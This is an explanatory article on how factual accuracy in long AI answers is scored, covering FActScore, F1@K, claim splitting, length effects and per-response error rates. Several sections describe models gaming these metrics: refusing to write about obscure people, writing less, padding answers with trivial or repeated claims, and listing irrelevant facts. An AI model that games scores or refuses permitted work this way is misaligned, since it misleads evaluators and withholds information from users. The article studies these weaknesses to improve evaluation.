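In one annotated example, a model wrote that Ylona Garcia had appeared in TV shows including *ASAP* and two others. Annotators labeled eight claims from this sentence. Wikipedia supported four of them: that she had appeared in various TV shows, that *ASAP* was one of them, what the letters stand for, and that *ASAP* is a TV show. It did not support the two claims that she had appeared in the other shows. The annotators marked the last two claims, that those were TV shows, as irrelevant because they only expanded on unsupported claims. The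 sentence scores 4 out of 8, or 50%.

A FActScore of 50% doesn't mean that half the claims are false, because irrelevant claims also lower the score and some unsupported claims are true. When Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about obscure people, they found support for 3.

The table below gives the results that human annotators checked. The last column is calculated by giving each refusal a score of zero.

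| System | Response rate | Claims per biography | FActScore | Counting refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity AI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% |

Perplexity AI had web search, while the other two wrote from memory. All three results are now of historical interest only.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that uses a language model to compare each claim with passages from Wikipedia. They used it to score 12 models' biographies of 500 other people. PyPI's *FActScore* page, which documents the software they released, lists the results from two automatic checkers, one using ChatGPT and the other a version of Meta's LLaMA. The table below shows six of the models. The last column is the product of the response rate, the number of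 claims and the ChatGPT checker's score, so it is approximate.

| Model | Response rate | Claims per biography | Score, ChatGPT checker | Score, LLaMA checker | Supported claims per person requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 60.8 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 39 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 | 71.6% | 60.4% | 22 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100% | 17.1 | 55.6% | 46.3% | 10 |
| InstructGPT | 99.8% | 27.7 | 52.8% | 41.7% | 15 |
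| Vicuna 13B | 76.6% | 50.9 | 46.6% | 40.7% | 18 |
| StableLM 7B | 66.6% | 38.0 | 17.3% | 16.3% | 4 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT score so close together that the two checkers rank them in opposite orders. But for each person requested, GPT-4 supplied about 17 more supported claims than ChatGPT and only about 6 more unsupported ones. Most readers would surely consider GPT-4 the better biographer, but they couldn't tell that from the scores alone.

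Vicuna 13B also made more supported claims per person than Alpaca 65B, about 18 compared with 10. In this case its lower score seems fair, because it made about 13 more unsupported claims per person and only about 8 more supported ones.

### Refusals and short biographies

A model can raise its FActScore by refusing to write about obscure people. ChatGPT's human-checked score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. On a test with equal numbers of people from these two groups, a model with the same scores would get 48% if it wrote about everyone. If it refused to write about the obscure people, it would get 80%, though the biographies it did write would be no more accurate than before.

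ChatGPT refused more often than InstructGPT, and Min and colleagues think this probably helped its score. Scoring refusals as zero cuts ChatGPT's lead from about 16 percentage points to 8. But this adjustment is harsh, because it gives a refusal the same score as a biography in which every claim is wrong.

Writing less can also raise a model's score. In all three systems that annotators checked, the later parts of a biography had lower precision than the earlier parts, so a model that stopped early would leave out its least reliable claims.

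The software penalizes very short answers, which the paper's formula doesn't do. By default, it lowers the score of any biography with fewer than 10 claims (about two sentences), so a model could cut its biographies from 40 claims to 11 without penalty. Alpaca's biographies, the shortest in the comparison, still averaged about 17 claims. According to the software's PyPI page, the penalty usually doesn't change the ranking.

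Short answers can still score poorly. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a model trained to prefer the shortest of its own answers. The model made very few claims, but its factual precision was still poor. A shorter answer is more precise only if the model leaves out a larger share of its false claims than of its true ones.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model may get a higher score by refusing too often or writing too little. They recommend publishing the response rate and the number of claims alongside the score, as they did. Readers can then see whether a high-scoring model also provided much information.

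### Giving credit for information

Some researchers prefer a single score that rewards a model for giving more information as well as for being right. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, a different team from the one that wrote SimpleQA, introduced three tools for producing such a score. LongFact is a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, discards irrelevant ones and checks the rest with Google searches. F1@K combines precision with a measure of how much information the answer contains.

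If an answer makes n claims, of which S are supported, then

precision = S / n

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

K is the number of supported claims that earns full credit for quantity. Supported claims beyond K don't raise recall any further.

In this invented example, biography A makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and biography B makes 40 claims, 32 of them supported.

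| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 9 | 32 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 | 8 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |
| Recall at K = 40 | 22.5% | 80% |
| F1 at K = 40 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Recall at K = 10 | 90% | 100% |
| F1 at K = 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Precision favors A. F1 favors A very slightly when K is 10, but it favors B at every whole number from 11 up, and by a wide margin when K is 40. Someone who wants a sentence for a conference program would set K low and choose A, while someone researching an encyclopedia article would set it high and probably prefer B, if they can check its claims.

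F1@K has the same loophole as SimpleQA's F-score. When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (n + K).

This has the same form as the F-score, so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At K = 40, any added claim with more than an 18% chance of being supported would raise biography A's expected score. Once an answer has K supported claims, another claim helps only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's precision, so there is much less incentive to guess.

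Real models have ranked differently on precision and F1. In the LongFact results summarized by Bang and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, 95.0%, which requires a precision of at least about 90%, so its precision was at most about 3 percentage points below Haiku's. The published scores imply that GPT-4 Turbo gave roughly 92 supported claims per answer and Haiku 39. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were probably more useful, unless the reader wanted a short answer.

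Haiku, which kept its SimpleQA errors down by declining most of the questions, seems to have done so on LongFact by writing less.

The main objection to F1@K concerns how K is chosen. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) points out that Jerry Wei and colleagues based K on the median number of claims that a group of models produced. If those models had made more claims, an answer would have needed more claims to count as complete. The right number also depends on the question and on how much detail the person wants.

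VeriScore, a later method that counts only verifiable claims, sets K to the median number of claims for each dataset instead. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call such a constant "semi-arbitrary" and note that VeriScore's recall can exceed 100%. They prefer to report the number of supported claims alongside precision. This seems better when there is room for two numbers, because readers can calculate F1 for any K.

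### Splitting sentences and padding answers

All these measures depend on what counts as one claim. In the Ylona Garcia example, Wikipedia supported only one of the three shows the model named, but the sentence scored 50% because statements such as "*ASAP* is a TV show" counted as separate claims. People also don't always agree with how a model splits sentences. Min and colleagues' annotators split InstructGPT's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

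Suppose a biography says that Michael Collins was the command module pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. This could count as one claim. It could also count as four, if the splitter adds that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a command module pilot, and that he was a pilot. If the biography makes only one other claim, which is false and can't be split, its precision is 50% when the sentence counts as one claim and 80% when it counts as four.

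Finer splitting has less effect on precision when it divides true and false statements equally, but it still changes F1@K. If a splitter turned each claim in biography A into two without any change to the text, the biography's precision would stay at 90%, with 18 of 20 claims supported, but its F1 at K = 40 would rise from 0.36 to 0.60.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that FActScore is sensitive to the method used to split text into claims, and warns that a method that produces higher scores doesn't necessarily split the text better. Smaller changes to the method affect the score less. Giving the splitter fewer examples to imitate added 1.3 claims on average but changed FActScore by only 0.06%.

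A model can also inflate its precision by padding an answer with claims that are almost certainly true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. To test how far this could go, they trained one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of trivial claims, and another to repeat easy facts in different words and list several alternatives when a fact was uncertain.

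| Biographies by Mistral 7B | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after training on trivial biographies, far higher than Mistral scored when writing normally.

Jiang and colleagues apply a filter called CORE after splitting a biography into claims and before checking them. CORE never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, so a paraphrase isn't counted as a second claim. It weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only obvious things, such as that the subject exists and is a person, and keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight. With the filter, GPT-2's score on its trivial biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.68%, while the score for ordinary Mistral biographies fell by only about 4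 points.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a splitting method that produces smaller claims. Ordinary Mistral biographies scored about the same as before with it, at 53.9%, but the trivial ones fell from 83.0% to 75.9%. The choice of splitting method may therefore matter most for unusual writing, although this comparison covers only two methods and one model's ordinary biographies.

The models that wrote these padded biographies were trained to do so, and the results are obviously poor answers. They show how easily a developer could raise the score, but not that any company has done so. The risk is greatest when developers train models to maximize factual precision.

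### Why longer answers are less precise

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured the effect of length by changing only the requested word count. They had GPT-4o write biographies of the 183 people from Min and colleagues' test in about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and describe 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, at the same lengths.

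The method checked each claim against a Wikipedia page and then, if the page didn't support it, against Google results. The second check matters because a biography often includes facts that belong on another page. The Wikipedia article on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't say who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the article on the film does. On 786 claims, the method agreed with human judges 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore. The judges could search the whole internet, which put FActScore at a disadvantage because it relies on Wikipedia alone.

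Precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The share of unsupported claims in the biographies therefore rose from 5.5% to 9.5%, an increase of more than two thirds. Two models with the same knowledge could get noticeably different scores if one usually wrote longer answers.

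About 89.5% of the claims in the additional 400 words were correct, assuming that the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of words and that the first 100 words were as accurate as the short version. A reader who wanted detail might well accept that level of accuracy.

One of three explanations Zhao and colleagues tested was that early errors lead to later ones. A claim that followed an unsupported claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported itself, but the correlation was only about 0.1 and disappeared for claims further along. They also changed details in the first sentence of each biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. This lowered the first sentence's precision by 14 percentage points, but the combined precision of the later sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was unchanged.

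GPT-4o might also have become less accurate simply because the preceding text was longer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking for a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on the person's career, and scoring only the career section. The career section's precision stayed between about 92% and 93% as the earlier section grew from 100 words to more than 400.

The remaining explanation is "facts exhaustion", in which a model begins with what it knows best and has to use less certain details to fill the remaining space. To test this, the researchers compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words divided equally between two parts. For early life and career, GPT-4o's precision was 86.0% when it wrote 400 words on either topic alone, and 88.3% when it wrote 200 words on each. Other pairs of topics showed differences of about 2 to 3 percentage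 points.

This is good evidence that precision falls when a model has to say more about the same topic. It doesn't directly show that GPT-4o ran out of reliable knowledge, because Zhao and colleagues couldn't inspect what the model knew and tested only one model. But the result fits Min and colleagues' finding that later claims are less accurate. It also suggests that researchers could compare two models more fairly by asking both for responses of the same length, much as they compare short answers at equal attempt rates.

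### Training a model for precision

If longer answers are less precise, rewarding a model for precision may make its answers shorter. Chen and colleagues at Meta encountered this problem when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to reason before giving long factual answers. They report that when they optimized only for factuality, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed responses, since it is easier to state one fact correctly than 50.

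Adding a reward for the amount of detail created another problem. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and many supported claims but contained almost no information about Wildes.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts. For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, it is

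F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

The first part is nearly the same as precision. The second rewards detail, with each extra claim adding less than the one before. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. This term discourages irrelevant facts. λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance.

They tested different versions of the reward on six sets of prompts. The last column of the table below gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The claim counts are averages per answer.

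| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

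In this comparison, the precision-only model gave more supported claims than the original, so it didn't show the loss of detail that Chen and colleagues describe. Its problem was relevance, since GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. GPT-4o's preference was weakest for the answers from the model with the highest precision, 74.5%.

Chen and colleagues' main model was the version rewarded for precision and relevance, with no explicit reward for detail. Its unsupported claims fell by about half, from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, while its supported claims rose by 23%. This is a real improvement, because a model that had only learned to write less would have lost supported claims too.

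The model in the last row has almost the same precision as the main model, 67.0% compared with 68.1%, but its answers contain 52% more supported claims and 57% more unsupported ones. That is about six more unsupported claims per answer, yet the two models would look equally reliable to someone who saw only their precision.

All of these measurements came from automatic graders. Chen and colleagues used different models to check claims in training and in evaluation, but both checkers followed the VeriScore method, and no human checked the results. Some of the improvement could come from the trained model writing in ways that score well under this method.

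### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Counting supported claims rewards any true statement, whether or not a reader needs it. In 2026, two research teams tried to measure omissions directly by starting with the facts that a good answer should contain.

Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents about each question, extract a list of facts, and have a language model rate each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, and a weighted version gives more credit for the important ones. Adding true but unrelated facts to a biography therefore no longer raises its recall.

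On a sample of 200 LongFact prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall of six models, 44.4%, and the lowest precision, 28.6%. It also wrote the most, with about 8 claims per expected fact. GPT-4o mini wrote about 5 claims per expected fact and had the highest precision, 38.6%, with a recall of 42.6%. Gemini's longer answers covered only 1.8 percentage points more of the expected facts than GPT-4o mini's.

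Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but in their own results, three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact.

Their precision figures are also very low, probably because a claim counts as supported only if the retrieved documents confirm it. Llama 3.1 8B got 8.0% on biographies of the 183 people used by Min and colleagues. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested the same model on the same people with VeriScore, and it got 25.9%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

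*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, another benchmark from Meta. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question, about a photograph of jollof rice, asks for the dish's name, key ingredients and preparation. Each question comes with a checklist of about 15 items. Where many answers would be acceptable, an item may require only a certain number of them, such as any two of seven dishes that use an ingredient.

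A language model decides whether the answer meets each item, partly meets it, omits it or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of items in these categories, the score for a group of items is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

An answer that meets eight of ten items scores 0.80 if it omits the other two and 0.33 if it contradicts them. The final score is a weighted average in which essential items count for 60%, valuable items for 30% and background items for 10%.

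The table below gives results for five of the 14 models. The last column is calculated by leaving out the omitted items.

| Model | GAMUT score | Omitted | Contradicted, of all items | Contradicted, of items addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
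| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 14.5% |

GPT-4o, by far the oldest of these models, contradicted a smaller share of the checklist than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its rate was the second-lowest of all 14 models, mostly because it left out more than half of the items. It contradicted 7.4% of the items it addressed, compared with 5.8% for Gemini. The two rates rank these models differently for the same reason that errors per question and errors per attempt can on short-answer tests.

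Omissions were far more common than contradictions for every model. However, the checklist covers only the facts its writers expected, so it may miss false statements about anything else. GAMUT therefore measures how complete an answer is better than how many errors it contains.

Some of the omissions also came from failing to recognize the subject of the photograph. When Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues named the subject in the question instead, GPT-4o's score rose from 34.2% to 56.5%, about 3 points behind Claude Opus 4.8.

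Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it drafted the questions and checklists. Even after people revised them, the checklists may contain more of the facts that Gemini tends to mention. Gemini also graded the answers, but the ranking of the 14 models was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 graded instead, which rules out favoritism in grading.

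## Errors per claim and errors per response

Factual precision measures how often the individual claims in a model's answers are correct. But a chatbot user may care more about whether anything in the response is wrong. For long answers, developers therefore publish both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain at least one error. When a model starts writing longer responses, the first rate can fall while the second rises.

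### From claims to responses

Let e be the share of a model's claims that are wrong and n the number of claims in a response. If every claim is equally likely to be wrong, and errors are independent (one error makes another neither more nor less likely), the chance that all n claims are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose a model gets 5% of its claims wrong and makes 7 claims per response, so about 30% of its responses contain at least one error. Its successor gets 4% of its claims wrong but makes 14 per response, so about 44% of its responses contain at least one error. To stay at 30% with twice as many claims, the successor would have to cut its claim error rate to about 2.5%.

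The error rate per response suits someone who uses an answer as a whole. A lawyer who files a brief with one invented precedent is in trouble even if the rest of the brief is good. The main objection to this measure is that it counts a 40-claim response with one wrong date the same as a response that is wrong throughout. A model can also lower its error rate per response by writing one-sentence answers.

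The claim rate doesn't rise just because a model gives more detail, and it suits someone who wants a single fact from a longer answer. But a model can lower its claim rate by padding its answers, and the rate doesn't show how many false statements a person will read. In the example, the successor has the lower claim rate but averages 0.56 wrong claims per response, up from 0.35. It also makes twice as many correct claims, so many people would still prefer it.

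### Where the formula goes wrong

Errors often come in clusters. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get a whole paragraph wrong.

If 100 responses contain 10 claims each and 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the claim error rate is 5%. The share of responses with an error can be anywhere from 5%, if the wrong claims fill five responses, to 50%, if no response has more than one. The formula 1 − 0.95^10 gives about 40%, which is right only if the errors are independent.

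Differences between questions have a similar effect. If half the questions are so easy that the model makes no errors, and it gets 10% of its claims wrong on the other half, its overall error rate per claim is still 5%. But only about 33% of the responses will contain an error, even if errors within each response are independent.

The formula also fails when the two rates cover different kinds of errors. Some developers count every error in the claim rate but only "major" errors in the response rate. If one error in five is major, a claim error rate of 5% means that 1% of claims contain a major error, and about 10% of ten-claim responses will contain at least one.

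The checker's mistakes also add up over a response. If it wrongly flags 1% of true claims, it will flag at least one claim in about 7% of error-free seven-claim responses and 13% of error-free 14-claim responses. This makes the per-response error rate even more unfair to long answers.

### A test on legal questions

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) includes enough figures to check the formula. The study covered eight systems that retrieve legal texts and use a language model to write an answer from them. Each system combines one of two search methods, BM25 or E5, with one of four models. The questions were about the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code.

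A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference material contradicted it or didn't support it, so some of the claims counted this way may be true. The table gives results for five systems on the 149 GDPR questions. The last column is calculated from the first two using the formula.

| System | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
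| BM25 and GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% |
| BM25 and GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 33% |
| E5 and GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 19% |
| E5 and Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| E5 and Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 60% |

BM25 with GPT-4 hallucinates in a smaller share of its claims than E5 with Mixtral, but in a much larger share of its answers, because it makes more than twice as many claims. BM25 with GPT-5 has half the hallucination rate per claim of E5 with GPT-4, but exactly the same share of its answers contain a hallucination.

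The claim rates seem to be averages of each answer's own rate, which gives short answers as much weight as long ones. Das and colleagues also report how many answers had one hallucinated claim, how many had two, and so on. Dividing all the hallucinated claims by all the claims gives about 3.1% for BM25 with GPT-4 and 4.3% for E5 with Mixtral, so which system looks better still depends on whether errors are measured per claim or per response.

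The formula's estimate is 2 to 12 percentage points too high for seven of the eight systems, as would happen if hallucinations clustered in the same answers. The estimates are still close enough to be useful, and most answers with a hallucination had only one.

Das and colleagues also give stricter rates that count only contradicted claims as errors. These should never exceed the ordinary rates, but for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict rate per answer is 16.6% and the ordinary one is 8.3%. Either the two rates come from different checking methods or one of them is wrong.

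### GPT-5 in ChatGPT conversations

In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI reported both rates for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The claim rate covers minor and major errors, while the response rate covers only major ones. A chart from OpenAI also gives the number of correct claims per response. The last column below is calculated from the claim rate and the number of correct claims.

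| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

These rates are far lower than the same models' error rates on SimpleQA, which has harder questions and which OpenAI ran without browsing.

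The number of correct claims helps show whether a model became more accurate or only wrote less. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.5 fewer correct claims per response and 0.8 fewer wrong ones. If o3 had written shorter responses with the same accuracy, it would have lost about seven correct claims for every wrong one, so gpt-5-thinking is more accurate.

o3 and GPT-4o change places depending on the rate. o3 has a very slightly lower claim rate but a higher response rate, and it made about one more claim per response. The differences are small enough to be chance.

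The formula predicts that about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 70% of o3's contain an error. The published figures are much lower because they leave out minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster. If errors were independent, about one in seven of gpt-5-thinking's errors would have to be major to match the published figures, compared with about one in five for the other three models. So gpt-5-thinking's errors may be less serious as well as rarer, though more clustering among its errors would produce the same figures.

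A language model with web access extracted the claims and graded them. People who checked the claims agreed with it about whether they were true 75% of the time. Disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with the 4.5% rate being measured. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exact rates are still uncertain.

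OpenAI also tested its reasoning models on biographies and LongFact prompts, but reported only errors per claim. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors per claim as o3, both with and without browsing. OpenAI used o3 as the grader.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that responses with errors were 30% less common from GPT-5.2 Thinking than from GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI noted that error rates per claim are far lower than error rates per response because most responses contain many claims. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both rates and describes the new model more modestly, as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors.

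According to Aigazine, a website that summarized the update's charts, GPT-5 Thinking now had errors in 1.1% of its claims and major errors in 7.3% of its responses. If those figures are right, the model's error rate per claim was a quarter of what OpenAI had published in August, while its rate of responses with major errors was 50% higher. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, settings or grader. A grader that split responses into more claims could lower the error rate per claim without lowering the error rate per response. Whatever the reason, readers should compare models within one of these documents and not between them.

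### GPT-5.5 and its longer answers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a harder set of conversations, in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Compared with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", but its responses contained an error 3% less often. OpenAI says this gap arises because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

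The wording of the first figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means the share of correct claims rose by 23%, for example from 70% to 86%. This is possible only if GPT-5.4 got no more than about 81% of its claims right, since the new share can't exceed 100%. OpenAI more likely means the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, since it usually describes improvements this way. Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that a related model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations.

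On that reading, the two percentages show roughly how much longer the responses became. When errors are rare and independent, the share of responses with an error is close to n × e. The claim error rate is now 0.77 times what it was and the response rate 0.97 times, so the number of claims must have grown by a factor of

0.97 / 0.77 ≈ 1.26.

GPT-5.5 therefore made about a quarter more claims per response. OpenAI chose these conversations for their errors, so errors may not be rare in them, but this changes the estimate very little. Even if 80% of GPT-5.4's responses had contained an error, the increase in claims per response would be about 21%.

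A person reading GPT-5.5's responses would therefore see about as many false statements as before, and at least a quarter more true ones. This is an improvement if the person wanted the additional claims, but someone who asked a simple question and has to check every claim will have more of them to check.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, wasn't sure that the result showed a general improvement. He pointed out that any new model should have a small advantage on conversations where older models had already failed, but that making more claims works against it when errors are counted per response.

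### Correcting for length

OpenAI already corrects for length on another test. HealthBench consists of conversations about health, and graders score each response against a list of criteria. Longer responses tend to meet more of the criteria, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. To measure this effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line. If a model's responses average L characters, then

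adjusted score = score − k × (L − 2,000) / 500.

The value of k is 2.99 points on the main version of HealthBench, 3.92 on a harder subset, 1.47 on a version for clinicians, and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Responses shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

| Model | Average length in characters | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
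| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score of the five before the adjustment and the lowest after it.

A similar correction could work for the share of responses with an error, though it would have to favor long responses instead of penalizing them. A straight line would eventually give rates above 100%, so the formula for independent errors is a better starting point. If a share P of responses contain an error at n claims each, the share at a standard length of m claims would be

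1 − (1 − P)^(m/n).

In the GPT-5 results, o3 made about 8.8 claims per response and gpt-5-thinking about 7.5. Adjusting o3 to 7.5 claims lowers its share of responses with errors from 22.0% to about 19%, still about four times gpt-5-thinking's 4.8%, so claim count explains very little of the difference between them. Adjusting o3 to GPT-4o's 7.8 claims gives about 19.7%, just below GPT-4o's 20.6%, so o3 then has the lower error rate per response as well as per claim.

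If errors were independent and both rates counted the same errors, this would always happen, and the adjusted rate would add no information beyond the claim rate. The adjusted rate is worth calculating because real errors cluster and differ in severity.

The correction formula doesn't account for Zhao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's claims became less accurate as its biographies got longer. OpenAI's method of running the same models at several verbosity settings would capture that effect, but a correction based on OpenAI's models might not suit another company's. Crediting long responses would also encourage padding with trivial facts.

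A length correction can fail for responses outside the range of lengths used to create it. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol's HealthBench responses averaged 977 characters, below that range. They covered fewer of the criteria, and the bonus for brevity didn't make up for it. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2 after adjustment, 3.8 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI reports for GPT-6

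Correcting for length requires the number of claims per response, or at least the response's length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes neither for its hallucination test. The test again uses conversations that users had flagged, but OpenAI now reports only whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. The second measure is a useful addition because an answer can't do worse on it just by including more facts.

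OpenAI concludes that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Shorter responses probably don't explain this, since the two models' HealthBench responses were almost the same length.

OpenAI draws the same conclusion about GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, but response length could matter a great deal here. The two models' HealthBench responses were about 45% and 35% shorter, respectively, than those of the models they replaced. If GPT-6 Sol also made 45% fewer claims in the flagged conversations, and each claim was as likely to be wrong as before, the share of responses with an error would fall from, say, 40% to about 24%. GPT-6 Sol may well be more accurate per claim than the older model, but the share of responses with errors can't establish that on its own.

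### The 4.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra

A different hallucination rate got more attention when Astra came out on September 3, 2026. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post. In the first copies, the rate was 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 that afternoon, the figures were 2% and 9.4%. By the next evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures.

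This rate probably measures misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, not errors about the world. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the figure under "Alignment" as the result of an "internal hallucination benchmark". The post also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims, and says that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make them. The benchmark and the evaluation are very likely the same, since Sol's 12.2% is 2.9 times Astra's 4.2%. A typical failure would be a model saying that it can send an email when it can't. The 4.2% therefore shouldn't be compared with gpt-5-thinking's 4.5%, which is an error rate for factual claims in ordinary conversations.

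OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the post would give its best estimate of how the publicly available models perform. This plausibly explains why figures change, but not why these changed back. A variation of a few points is also as large as Astra's entire rate. That afternoon's figures would have made Astra's advantage over its predecessor nearly fivefold instead of threefold.

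Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. With 500 items, the drop from 4.2% to 2% would mean 11 fewer failures, but with 50 items it would mean only one. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, considered late changes normal before a launch but wanted companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

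## Whether reasoning models became less reliable or only answered more

A model that declines fewer questions can give more right answers and more wrong ones. This seems to have happened with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 as the successor to its reasoning model o1. Reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and programming, but on one of OpenAI's tests, o3 gave about twice as many false answers as o1. It also gave more right answers, and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims.

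### o1, o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate" on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. (OpenAI's web copy is misdated March 1, 2024.) The last three columns below follow from those two figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Attempt rate | Wrong, of attempts | Error rate when not correct |
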